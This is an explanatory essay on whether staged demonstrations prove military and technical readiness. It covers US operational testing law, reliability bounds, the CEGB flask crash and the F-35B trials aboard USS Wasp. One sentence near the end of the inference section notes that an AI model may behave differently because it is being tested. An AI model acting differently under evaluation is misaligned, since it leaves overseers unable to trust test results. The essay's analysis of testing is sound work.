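# Do Demonstrations and Showcase Evaluations Establish Operational Readiness?

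## What is a demonstration, what is an operational test, and what does readiness mean?

Armed forces, weapons contractors and AI developers often stage an event at which a system performs well, then cite it as evidence that the system is ready for real use. The US Marine Corps did so in 2015 after flying F-35B fighters from the assault ship USS Wasp. This inference can be sound, but it can fail if the organisers picked good weather, the manufacturer's engineers stood by with spare parts, or the system worked for a morning when its users will need it for a month.

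People rely on staged events because real use comes late. Across 79 major American weapon programmes, the expected wait for a first usable capability averaged about 12 years, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. During those years officials have to decide whether to keep funding the weapon, start production and send it to troops, and there is seldom a war in which to try it before they decide.

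### Seven kinds of event

A demonstration is an event held to show that a system or unit can do something, under conditions the organisers choose. Several other kinds of event look much the same to spectators. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who chooses the conditions, who takes part, what the observers measure, and what decision follows.

| Event | Who chooses the conditions | Who takes part | What observers measure | What decision follows |
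|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The organisers, often the developer or the service that wants the system | Often picked crews, with the developer's engineers at hand | Whether the system can do the thing at all | None by rule; in practice funding, publicity or further work |
| Showcase evaluation | Someone with a stake in the result | Whoever is likely to do well | Performance on favourable tasks, or the favourable part of the results | A purchase, a release or an announcement |
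| Developmental test | Programme engineers, in government and at the contractor | Engineers and test crews, sometimes ordinary operators | Faults, and performance against the specification | Design changes; the start of initial production |
| Operational test | A military test agency independent of the developer | Typical users | Effectiveness and suitability | Full-rate production |
| Exercise | A commander or a higher headquarters | Whole units and their staffs | How well the unit carries out set tasks | More training, or deployment |
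| Inspection | Inspectors from outside the unit, working from a standard | The unit as the inspectors find it | Compliance with the standard | A rating and a list of things to fix |
| Certification | The authority that owns the standard | Officials who review the evidence | Whether the evidence meets the standard | Permission to deploy, operate or sell |

The categories overlap, and an event's name is a poor guide to its category. An event that its organisers call an operational test is a demonstration if they chose the conditions to suit the system. Unlike the others, certification usually produces no new evidence. An official signs based on earlier tests, exercises and inspections, so the certification is about as reliable as they were.

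A showcase evaluation is one in which somebody selected the tasks, conditions or reported results in a way that favours the thing being evaluated. This doesn't require lying, and the selection can happen after the test. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) describes the scoring conferences that weapon testers hold, in which six to eight people, including representatives of the programme manager, review possible failures and decide which ones count. There is a good reason to do this, since some failures come from the test range rather than the missile. But every failure the group excludes improves the score, which some members may want.

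Outsiders most often confuse developmental tests with operational tests. Engineers run a developmental test to find faults and check a design against its specification, and they may test only a single component or a computer model. In an operational test, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions. Having soldiers at the controls does not make a test operational, because Pentagon policy, in an extract from the Department of Defense (2023), also calls for actual operators to run whole missions during developmental testing. They do so in a controlled environment to reduce the risk of surprises later.

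The operational test adds the people, systems and conditions around the weapon. The National Research Council describes it as a look at a fully integrated set of systems, perhaps the first and only such look before the weapon enters service. The full configuration is the complete system as people will use it, with its equipment, software, crew, support and surrounding systems. Representative conditions are test conditions that match real use in the respects that affect the result. The dust, the jamming and the supply of spare parts probably have to match, but the colour of the hangar does not.

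### The operational test in US law

Section 139 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code defines operational test and evaluation as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether weapons, equipment or munitions are effective and suitable for combat use "by typical military users", and the evaluation of the test's results. Section 4171 bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batch, until it has completed an initial operational test. Before the test, a civilian official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, must approve the plan and its funding in writing. Afterwards, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable. The final decision on full-rate production must wait until Congress has that report.

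The law also limits the manufacturer's role. Employees of the system's contractor may not take part in conducting the initial operational test, except to do what the Pentagon plans for them to do in combat. If the manufacturer's technicians will maintain a radar in wartime, for example, a test without them would be less realistic. A firm that helped develop, build or test the system may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance, unless its only role was testing on the government's behalf. The Director may not hire advisers who worked on the system, but can waive this rule in writing, and the Pentagon's inspector general then reviews the waiver. A computer model, a simulation or a study of design documents cannot satisfy the testing requirement on its own.

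The definition covers a "key component" as well as a whole weapon, so a test can meet it without the full configuration. Section 4171 ties the test to a production decision, not to a declaration of readiness. It does not forbid a service to use a weapon earlier, but if the Pentagon decides to do so, the Director must send the report as soon as practicable.

Congress opened a third gap in December 2025 by creating an alternative pathway for programmes that the Secretary of Defense designates and for new programmes in software and certain related hardware. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the text. These programmes are exempt from the initial operational test. The services instead merge developmental and operational testing into one strategy and collect data continuously, including data from industry. The Director can see all the raw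 data and must evaluate it independently, but can no longer insist on a particular test plan or approve one in advance, and so has no veto over the test conditions.

### Why Congress created an independent test office

Before 1983 each service planned, ran and reported its own operational tests with little supervision. By the late 1960s critics complained that some test agencies answered to the organisations developing the weapons, that staff turned over quickly and that results rarely reached senior decision-makers directly. In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to report operational test results to it, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign the testing to commands independent of the developers.

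That did not remove the incentive to withhold bad results. The National Research Council explains that programme managers win promotion by getting a programme to its next milestone, and that bad news can delay or end it, so their staff have a reason to keep unfavourable data from legislators. Congress recognised this in the early 1980s, and it was a main reason for creating the new office. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) records worries that the services were not testing weapons thoroughly or realistically and that Congress was not getting complete and accurate information.

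The 1983 law therefore placed the Director outside the chain of people who buy weapons. Both the Director and the office are called DOT&E. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director can go directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, can send observers to any operational test, and may advise on developmental testing but not take responsibility for it. The service test agencies still run the tests. DOT&E approves the test plans, observes the tests, analyses the data, and reports on individual programmes and, once a year, on all of them.

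DOT&E's formal independence did not immediately produce candid reports. The office had no permanent director until April 1985 and was short of staff. When GAO examined six weapon systems that had reached the full-production decision by late 1987, it judged the operational testing inadequate to establish effectiveness and suitability. Every DOT&E report to Congress that GAO reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and the errors consistently made the weapon look better. The sample was small, and GAO chose the systems for recency and shared missions, but errors that consistently favor the weapon are hard to attribute to carelessness.

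By 1998 the National Research Council found that the office had corrected many of its early faults, such as copying passages word for word from the services' own reports. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined the opposite complaint, that DOT&E demanded too much. Military officials identified 42 of the 454 programmes under oversight in fiscal years 2010 to 2014 as having had serious disputes with the office. GAO studied ten of these and found DOT&E's concerns valid and substantive in all ten, though settling the disputes over two of them, a destroyer and the F-35, involved hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs.

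The office's position has since become less secure. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the Defense Secretary ordered staff cuts in May 2025. The December 2025 amendments then added a new duty at the top of the Director's list, which is to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. This duty is in tension with the independence from acquisition officials that the same section still guarantees, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.

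### Readiness of a system and readiness of a unit

A system is ready when it is effective, suitable and available. According to GAO, the Pentagon defines these terms more broadly than everyday usage does. Effectiveness is how well the system accomplishes its mission when representative people use it in the expected environment, against the expected threat, with the training and tactics they will actually have. Suitability is the degree to which a force can satisfactorily put the system into field use, given its reliability, safety, transportability and ability to work with other equipment. Availability is the share of the time that the system is fit to use when someone needs it.

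Unit readiness has other requirements: enough people with the right skills, working equipment, supplies and recent training. A squadron may have an excellent aircraft but lack the mechanics to keep it flying, and a well-trained crew may have a vehicle whose gun can't hit its targets. Evidence about the aircraft is therefore of little use in judging whether the squadron is ready, and a good inspection of the squadron does not show that the aircraft performs well.

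Readiness is the ability to carry out an assigned mission now, at the required scale and for the required time, so a claim of readiness should specify all three. In a hypothetical squadron of twelve aircraft, each is fit to fly on 60 per cent of mornings and breaks down independently of the others. On an average morning, about seven can fly. The chance that at least four can fly is over 98 per cent, so the squadron looks ready for a four-aircraft mission. The chance that at least ten can fly is about 8 per cent. If the mission needs four aircraft every morning for thirty days, the chance of never falling short drops to about 63 per cent. Real breakdowns cluster because aircraft share mechanics and spare parts, so an actual squadron's figures would differ, but its readiness would still depend on the mission.

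The mission can also change after the test. Under the guidance in DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a programme should re-evaluate the system's survivability and lethality, and potentially its effectiveness, if the environment, threats or targets change significantly. A favourable operational test result applies to the conditions of that test and becomes less applicable as those conditions change.

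### Tests of AI models before release

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its developer releases or uses it. Developers do most of this testing themselves, and some give early access to outside evaluators or to government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with which safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Most of this was still voluntary in early 2026. A developer typically chooses the tasks, the scaffold (the software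 that gives the model tools, memory and instructions) and how much effort goes into elicitation, or drawing out the model's best performance. Section 4171 bars a weapons contractor from setting criteria of that kind for the operational test of its own product. Operational tests of AI inside weapons have separate rules, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

### What demonstrations are for

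A demonstration can be useful even if it would be worthless as an operational test. Its plainest purpose is proof of concept, which means showing that something can work at all before anyone pays to make it work reliably. Congress sometimes asks for this. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists improving cybersecurity and maintenance "by demonstrating real-time monitoring capabilities on weapon systems" among the benefits of the 2026 defence act. This wording omits a step, because monitoring equipment improves maintenance only after the services have fitted it and mechanics act on the readings.

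Demonstrations also train the people who take part, reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix, and let users try a prototype before the design is final. GAO found that leading companies work this way, in repeated cycles of design, testing and user feedback, and it urged the Pentagon to do the same. For these purposes a failure in front of users is useful, and an organiser who wants to learn has good reason to make the conditions hard.

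Deterrence and fundraising, by contrast, favour showing success. A government that launches a missile to deter a rival wants the rival to conclude that the missile works, and gains nothing by publishing failed launches. A programme office or company that needs money has to show its backers something that works, which is proper, because no sensible legislature would fund a weapon that nobody had ever seen work. Problems arise when one event has to serve both kinds of purpose. Engineers may want to try the system in a crosswind on the day the appropriations committee visits, while the programme manager will probably prefer to wait until the wind drops.

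## What can be inferred from a successful demonstration?

Suppose the programme manager gets a calm day and the weapon hits its target in front of the committee. Someone will then propose that the weapon is ready. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The weapon hit the target at the demonstration.
2. It would hit at some high rate if the crew repeated the demonstration many times.
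3. It would hit at about the same rate in combat.
4. That rate is high enough for the mission.

Spectators can check only premise 1 by watching. Whether premise 4 holds depends on the mission, as it did for the hypothetical squadron of twelve aircraft. The argument usually fails at premise 2 or 3.

A successful demonstration may be cited for three kinds of claim. An existence claim is that the system can do the task at all, a rate claim is that it does so with a given frequency under stated conditions, and a transfer claim is that it will do so under the conditions of use. One success supports only the existence claim. That can be important. If most engineers believed that no missile could hit another in flight, a single hit would prove them wrong. But even an existence claim is limited to what the demonstration showed. If the target carried a radio beacon that guided the missile in, the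 hit shows only that the missile can hit a target with a beacon.

### How often does it work?

Let R be the system's reliability, the probability that it succeeds on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A cautious assessor wants the lowest R that is plausible given the results. By convention, this is the value at which n successes in a row would have a 5 per cent chance. Setting Rⁿ = 0.05 gives R = 0.05^(1/n), the 95 per cent lower confidence bound.

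After one success the bound is 5 per cent. A system that works one time in twenty would still produce a lone success one time in twenty, so a lone success can't rule it out by this standard. Joseph Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a manual for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, tabulates bounds of this kind, including those for records with failures in them. His method gives these figures:

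| Trials | Lower bound with no failures | Lower bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 47% | 25% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |

These are bounds, not best guesses. A system that succeeds ten times in a row may well be 99 per cent reliable, but one that is 74 per cent reliable would also succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty.

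To plan a test, an assessor rearranges the formula to find the number of trials needed. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives it as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of trials without a failure, C the confidence wanted and R the reliability to be shown. Showing 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 trials without a failure, and showing 99 per cent reliability at the same confidence takes 299. Showing 90 per cent reliability at that confidence takes 29 trials if none fails, but 46 if one does. Few programmes can afford to fire 59 large missiles, and demonstrations are rarely repeated that many times.

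The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2* lists the assumptions behind the calculation. Each trial must end in success or failure, the probability of success must stay the same from trial to trial, and no outcome may affect another. Demonstrations often violate the last two. Suppose a factory makes missiles in batches, and nine batches in ten are perfect while every missile in the tenth is a dud. The true reliability across all batches is 90 per cent. A crew that fires a hundred missiles from one batch has in effect run one trial, of that batch, and nine times out of ten it will see a hundred successes. The formula will then give a lower bound of 97 per cent, which is above the true reliability. An assessor who relies on that bound will therefore be wrong 90 per cent of the time, when the method should be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time.

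Ten launches on one calm morning test a system in only one set of weather conditions, and running a program a hundred times on the same input may provide no more evidence than running it once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests (2023)* presents a method in which assessors state in advance how confident they are that successive runs are independent, then calculate a conservative bound. The paper finds that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

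### Which attempts does the audience see?

Everything so far assumes that the assessor knows about all the attempts. If a system succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the chance that it fails five times running is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so a team that makes five attempts has about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. If the team releases only a film of a success, viewers will see the system work.

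Showing only the best of several attempts removes most of a demonstration's value as evidence. Suppose a good system succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 30 per cent. If viewers see a single attempt, announced beforehand, a success is three times as likely from the good system, which is modest but useful evidence. If they see the best of five attempts, the good system almost always produces a success and the poor one does so 83 per cent of the time, so a success is only 1.2 times as likely from the good system.

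A successful demonstration can make a system look more reliable than it is, even if nobody hides anything. If five companies each try once with a system that works 30 per cent of the time, at least one will probably succeed and issue a press release. A long record of successes can mislead in the same way if the team started counting after its latest failure. Restarting the count is reasonable if the engineers found the cause of the failure and changed the design, but then the team can't count successes from before the change either, because they belong to the old design.

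A team can avoid selective reporting by announcing the number of attempts beforehand and reporting every one. It can still select the conditions, for example by postponing its one announced attempt until the wind drops, and readers cannot detect this from the number of attempts.

### From working parts to a working whole

Developers often demonstrate one component at a time. For example, they may show the radar tracking a target one day and the launcher firing on another. Successful demonstrations of every component do not establish that the whole system is reliable. If a system needs all ten of its components to work, and each works 95 per cent of the time and fails independently of the others, the system will work only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

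For the whole system to reach 95 per cent, each component would have to reach about 99.5 per cent, and showing that for just one component at the usual confidence level would take nearly 600 trials without a failure. If the components tend to fail on the same occasions, perhaps because cold weather affects them all, the system does better than 60 per cent, reaching 95 per cent at best. Spare components also help. Two independent radars, each 95 per cent reliable, are 99.75 per cent reliable together if either one is enough.

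This arithmetic doesn't cover the connections between parts. A radar may track perfectly but send coordinates in a format the launcher can't read. A successful demonstration of the whole system is better evidence that the connections work than any number of component tests, since it shows that the parts have worked together at least once.

### Is the test enough like the use?

A perfect record of 59 trials would still leave premise 3 open. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie worked on this problem in *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of how Americans formed their beliefs about the accuracy of their nuclear missiles. Nobody has fought a war with intercontinental missiles, so the accuracy figures come from test flights. The US Air Force launched its test missiles west from Vandenberg, in California, to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a war, missiles of the same type would have flown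 north from silos in the middle of the country, over the Arctic to the Soviet Union.

Inferring wartime accuracy from the Pacific results requires a judgement that test and wartime flights are alike in the ways that matter. MacKenzie argues that critics can dispute this judgement, and that they did. Some argued that small variations in gravity along the untested northern path could push every warhead off target in the same direction. Defenders replied that they had measured the gravity field and allowed for it. Another hundred shots at Kwajalein would not have settled the dispute, because they would only have given a more precise measure of accuracy on the Pacific path, not shown whether accuracy would differ on the northern one.

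*Time's The Missile Gap (1964)* reports that Barry Goldwater, while campaigning for president, also insisted that American missiles were less reliable than officials had promised, and continued after the Defense Secretary publicly rebuked him. Goldwater had long distrusted missiles. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's discussion of MacKenzie, treats the episode as a case of people using technical arguments to defend a policy they already favoured.

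The "certainty trough" in that title is MacKenzie's term for how doubt about such figures varies between groups. People who produce the figures know how many adjustments went into them and have some doubts. Opponents of the programme have more doubts. The most confident people support the programme and use its figures but did not help produce them. The officials who attend demonstrations probably belong mostly to this group.

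*Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) highlights MacKenzie's question of whether, if we investigate far enough, we reach technical facts that nobody can rationally dispute. MacKenzie doubts that we do. Even if he is right, some judgements of similarity can still be better than others. Gravity, for example, can be measured, and a critic who still objects after the measurement has a weaker case than before.

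Bird-strike tests in civil aviation raise the same problem. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new jet engine, engineers run it at full climbing power on a stand and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes a sequence of one four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), then a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds, then sixteen three-ounce birds. After the large bird, the engine must not catch fire or throw fragments through its casing. After the smaller birds, it must also keep at least three quarters of its power and run for five minutes.

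Almost every detail of the FAA's bird-strike tests for engines is open to challenge. The FAA specifies the weight of the bird but not the species, and when an American Airlines engine sucked in a cormorant in 2004, the airline blamed the damage on the bird being chunkier and bonier than others. The tests use sixteen small birds to represent a flock, but one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. No test fires several large birds at once, although geese fly in flocks. Critics also want the birds to travel at 250 knots, the usual speed limit at low altitude, instead of the FAA's 200. The FAA replies that 200 knots puts more stress on the blades, which the pilots' association calls an unproven assumption.

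Downer concludes that there is an unbridgeable "epistemic gap" between a test and the world, and that nobody knows a complex machine well until they have long experience with it. "Unbridgeable" may be too strong, since he also points out that airliners routinely swallow birds with little trouble. But much of the evidence for that comes from years of flights, and a new weapon has no such record.

### The flask and the train

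Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguishes experiments from displays of virtuosity. In an experiment, the people in charge don't yet know the answer, and specialists may argue about what the result means. In a display, skilled people do something they already know they can do, and arrange it so that a lay audience will see a clear success. A physics lecturer who lets a heavy pendulum swing away from his nose and stands still while it comes back is giving a display. A display can mislead an audience that mistakes it for an experiment.

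His main example is a train crash. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in steel containers called flasks, and many people doubted that the flasks would survive an accident. CEGB held two public events in 1984 to persuade them.

On 6 March, CEGB engineers dropped a 48-tonne flask nine metres onto an unyielding anvil in an old quarry at Cheddar. They dropped it so that it would land on the edge of its lid, because scale-model tests had shown this to be one of the most damaging angles. The drop is one of the accident tests in the International Atomic Energy Agency's rules. According to the technical pack in CEGB's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the gap that opened between lid and body stayed well under two millimetres, and the seals had held at two millimetres in separate tests.

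The drop did not test CEGB's original flasks, only a new one of a forged design that CEGB was introducing to replace them, and that flask held steel rods in place of fuel. The test also left out the thirty minutes in a fire at 800°C that the agency's rules call for after the impact. CEGB calculated the effects of the fire instead, which the rules allow.

The more famous event took place on 17 July at Old Dalby in Leicestershire. A 140-tonne locomotive pulling three coaches hit a flask at about 100 miles per hour. The flask lay across the track on a derailed wagon, with its lid facing the train. More than 300 reporters and photographers attended, with a running commentary, and the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit* puts the television audience in the millions. The crash wrecked the locomotive and threw the flask about 55 metres. The pressure inside the flask fell by an amount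 the gauge could barely register.

For this event CEGB removed the wheel assemblies and brakes from the wagon and, for safety, the batteries and carbon dioxide bottles from the locomotive. Steel bars again replaced the fuel. The test included neither a fire after the impact nor a fall from a bridge. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007), an engineers' review of the whole programme, reports that surveyors visited 77 of the bridges on the flask routes and found 55 with drops of more than nine metres, the highest about 50 metres. Omitting a fall may be less serious than it sounds, because real ground gives way more than an anvil does, and the programme's analysts put the chance of a flask striking rock after a fall of over 20 metres at about one in a hundred million per year. They also estimated that a crash like the staged one would happen once in 75,000 years.

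The CEGB expected the flask to survive. Its calculations had put the peak force of a high-speed train crash at about half that of the nine-metre drop, and the flask had stayed intact in every quarter-scale rehearsal. The brochure for guests said the flask would "emerge unscathed" and described the event as "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise". The spectacular crash was a much less severe test of the flask than the drop. Tso and colleagues give the measured peak force as 29 meganewtons, against 75 in the drop.

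The chairman of CEGB, Sir Walter Marshall, presented the crash to the cameras as proof. He said the public had asked to see it done and that anyone it failed to convince would not "be convinced by anything". In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) quote him and interpret his words as a claim that the crash had shown the flasks to be safe. But it had shown only that one new flask survived one crash whose force CEGB had already calculated. The critics remained unconvinced, according to the trade magazine Commercial Motor.

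Collins's distinction is one of degree, and in this case it is a little unfair to the engineers. They put 24 channels of instruments on the flask and wrote down beforehand predictions that could have been wrong. The crash was a fair experiment on their calculations, but a much weaker one on what might happen in a real accident, which was the public's worry.

### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a success

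If the flask had split open at Old Dalby, nobody would have said that one trial proves little. Taking one failure more seriously than one success may seem unfair, especially since the arithmetic is symmetrical. One success in one trial gives a lower bound of 5 per cent on reliability, and one failure gives an upper bound of 95 per cent.

A failed demonstration is generally stronger evidence against readiness than a successful one is for it, partly because readiness usually requires a high success rate. A single failure counts against the claim at once, but a single success is weak support because mediocre systems normally succeed in a single trial too. Also, if the demonstration is easier than real use in every respect that matters, the system's success rate in use can be no higher than its rate in the demonstration. Failures that put an upper limit on the demonstration rate therefore limit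 the rate in use as well. Successes don't set a lower limit on the rate in use, because a system could succeed every time in calm weather and never in a storm.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose an official initially thinks a system is equally likely to be ready or unready, and that a ready system would pass an easy demonstration 95 per cent of the time and an unready one 70 per cent. The official should then put the chance that the system is ready at 58 per cent after a success and 14 per cent after a failure. If the demonstration were harder, so that a ready system would pass 80 per cent of the time and an unready one only 10 per cent, the chance would be 89 per cent after a success and 18 per cent after a failure.

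The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a single contrary case can refute a general theory, but that no number of favourable cases can establish it. Deborah Mayo, who discusses Popper in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2019), develops this idea into a severity requirement, under which data support a claim only if the test would probably have exposed any faults in it. An easy demonstration fails this requirement because it would not have exposed most of the faults that matter in use.

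A test failure can mislead if its cause would not occur in use, which is why weapon testers hold scoring conferences. In the bird tests, an engine that seems to have failed can still pass if two birds struck the same fan blade, which the FAA considers unrepresentative.

It can also be unclear which conditions are easier. The FAA maintains that a faster bird does less damage to an engine, although most people would guess the opposite. Until someone settles that question, nobody can infer from an engine's result at 200 knots whether it would pass or fail at 250.

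### When a few trials are enough

Engineers can reasonably reply to much of this that a single full-scale trial is rarely their only evidence. They already know the physics and have tested the parts, so they open new bridges without first driving 59 lorries over them.

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor include prior knowledge in the calculation, but it helps little without such knowledge. If the assessor starts by treating every value of R as equally likely, the bound after n successes is 0.05^(1/(n+1)), the same as the ordinary bound with one extra success. Ten successes then give 76 per cent instead of 74. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run*, a review of such methods, finds that with similarly cautious starting assumptions the Bayesian bounds soon converge on the ordinary ones.

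Strong prior evidence can justify a high bound after one successful demonstration, but the demonstration then adds little. If the earlier evidence deserves as much weight as 58 clean trials, one success brings the total to 59 and raises the bound from just under 95 per cent to 95 per cent, a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the earlier evidence deserves that weight.

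We can infer far more from a single trial when it tests a predictive model that covers many situations, as the flask programme illustrates. Tso and colleagues describe how CEGB's engineers worked out the rules for scaling an impact. If a quarter-size model of the same material strikes at the same speed, the strains should be the same as at full size, the dents should be a quarter as deep, and the impact should last a quarter as long. The engineers then dropped flasks at an eighth, a quarter, half and full size. After scaling, the peak decelerations recorded in CEGB's pack were 156 times gravity for the quarter-size model, 151 for the half-size model and 164 for the real flask. The full-scale drop was one trial of a flask, but it also checked a method that had predicted the result. If the method is sound, the cheap model tests at other angles and heights are also evidence about real flasks.

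The engineers also learned where scale models stop working. Cracks don't scale because the effect of a flaw of a given size depends on the thickness of the steel around it. In plates that buckled or tore, small models deformed less than the full-size ones, so a designer who relied on them would have underestimated the deformation. Bolts with a drain hole down the middle unexpectedly stretched less before breaking. For such cases, the review recommends testing at full size or copying the relevant details closely.

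A small number of trials may be enough to support a claim if the people making it know how the system could fail, the same mechanisms are at work in the trial and in use, and their model has predicted results that they did not yet have. Measuring a margin also helps a great deal. If a flask has withstood 75 meganewtons, there is good reason to be confident in it at 29. If the trial records only a pass at 29, the flask might still have split at 30.

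A successful demonstration supports stronger conclusions about a steel box than about a weapon system with software, a crew and an enemy. Software can fail on one input after handling a very similar one correctly, so a safety margin is hard to define. Crews vary and get tired, and an enemy who has seen the demonstration can prepare for it. An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. Engineers know in advance only some of the ways such a system could fail, so they need more trials, under conditions closer to real use.

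## What did the F-35B demonstration aboard USS Wasp show?

From 18 to 29 May 2015, the US Marine Corps flew F-35B fighters from USS Wasp, an assault ship off the American east coast. The F-35B is the version of the F-35 that takes off from a short deck and lands vertically. The ship carried six at a time, but seven took part because the Marines replaced one that had a fuel fault with another from shore. They called the event "Operational Test One".

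Michael Gilmore, director of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, wrote to the Pentagon's head of weapons buying on 22 July that the event was not an operational test "in either a formal or an informal sense of the term". He added that it could not show that the aircraft was effective or suitable for even limited combat, or ready for real deployments. Analysts working for DOT&E had stayed aboard throughout. The annexes to Gilmore's memo, *Observations on the Marine Corps F-35B Demonstration on USS Wasp* (2015), record what happened to each jet each day.

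The event took place because a formal operational evaluation had been cancelled. F-35 software arrives in numbered blocks, and the Marine Corps meant to enter service with Block 2B, which gave the jet a limited ability to fight. Preparations for the evaluation of Block 2B were due to begin in January 2015, but by early 2014 it was clear that the programme would not be ready, and the evaluation was cancelled that April. Each service would instead lead its own test events while the F-35's joint operational test team observed. The Marine Corps planned the Wasp deployment as an exercise in keeping the jets running at sea, ahead of declaring initial operational capability, the point at which a service announces that its first unit can use a new weapon.

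### Hours flown and jets that worked

The Marines wrote a flight schedule for each day, and DOT&E compared it with the hours they flew. The last column of the table shows how many of the six jets could fly at the end of each day.

| Date in May | Hours planned | Hours flown | Jets able to fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 19 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 21 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
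| 22 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 23 | 10.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 24 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 1 |
| 25 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 3 |
| 26 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 3 |
| 27 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 4 |
| 28 (maintenance day) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In total, the Marines flew 68.9 of 98.9 planned hours, about 70 per cent. This figure slightly overstates the aircraft's availability because schedulers planned each day around the jets they expected to have, as any squadron does. Of the 17 scheduled flights that did not take place, four were lost to weather, and DOT&E attributed the other 13 to a lack of working aircraft.

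On 23 May, eight flights were scheduled, with pairs of jets practising interceptions against each other. Only one jet, BF-23, flew that day. It made two flights alone, and the commander cancelled the rest to give the mechanics more time. BF-23 flew on every flying day of the demonstration and accounted for roughly a third of all flight hours, so an observer who followed only that jet would have overestimated how reliably the group flew.

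Over the eleven days, the jets were able to fly in 36 of 66 end-of-day reports, or 55 per cent. DOT&E estimated that a detachment of six needs about 80 per cent availability to keep sending four jets into combat together. If breakdowns were independent, at least four of the six jets would be working on about 90 per cent of days at 80 per cent availability, but on only 44 per cent of days at 55 per cent availability. On the Wasp, four or more were working on four of the eleven evenings, one of which followed a day set aside for repairs. DOT&E concluded that the Marines struggled to keep more than two or three jets flyable on a typical day.

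When the memo became public that September, UPI reported that the jets had failed to fly the hours required for combat readiness, but the memo contains no such requirement. The jets had flown less than the Marines' own daily schedule called for, and the Marines had not been trying to fly as much as possible.

### One flight or six sorties

Lieutenant General Jon Davis, the head of Marine aviation, gave reporters different figures just after the event. He said the six jets had flown 108 sorties and 85.5 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

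The number of sorties depends on how a sortie is defined. On 26 May a pilot in BF-23 made six short take-offs and six vertical landings in 96 minutes, rolling forward after some landings to take off again and refuelling twice with the engine running. DOT&E counted this as one flight, but the Marine Corps and most press reports would call it six sorties.

DOT&E's log adds up to about 60 flights and 100 take-offs by 28 May. Six more take-offs for the journey home bring the total to 106, close to Davis's 108 sorties. Over six jets and twelve days, 108 sorties come to 1.5 per jet per day, while DOT&E reported less than one flight per jet per day.

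The flight hours are harder to reconcile. DOT&E's daily totals leave out the flight home on 29 May. The flight out took 8.5 hours in all, so a similar return would bring the total to about 77 hours. Neither source accounts for the remaining eight or so.

Counting take-offs and landings is legitimate for some purposes. Pilots qualify for ship operations by landing on ships, so the number of landings measures their progress. But a combat sortie means flying somewhere, doing a job and coming back, often with weapons to reload afterwards. Six short flights around the ship provide little evidence of how often a jet could fly combat sorties.

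The six-hop flight also took place on press day. The schedule listed three of the first four missions as qualification flights, although all ten pilots had already qualified for daytime landings. DOT&E noted that these flights included many take-offs and landings for the press. One of the four missions was cancelled because a jet was unavailable.

### What was missing from the ship

DOT&E set out the conditions that a genuine operational test would have needed. Each missing condition could have hidden a different weakness.

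On a real deployment, more than 20 other aircraft would share the Wasp's decks and some of its ground equipment, but for this event the only others based aboard were three rescue helicopters. The spare room could have hidden delays from moving aircraft and waiting for space to work. For example, before mechanics can open a fuel tank, they have to clear it of fumes, which closes off a large part of the hangar and stops some work on other aircraft. The Marines also laid out the equipment for replacing an engine, and it covered so much floor that DOT&E warned of a significant effect on other units aboard a full ship.

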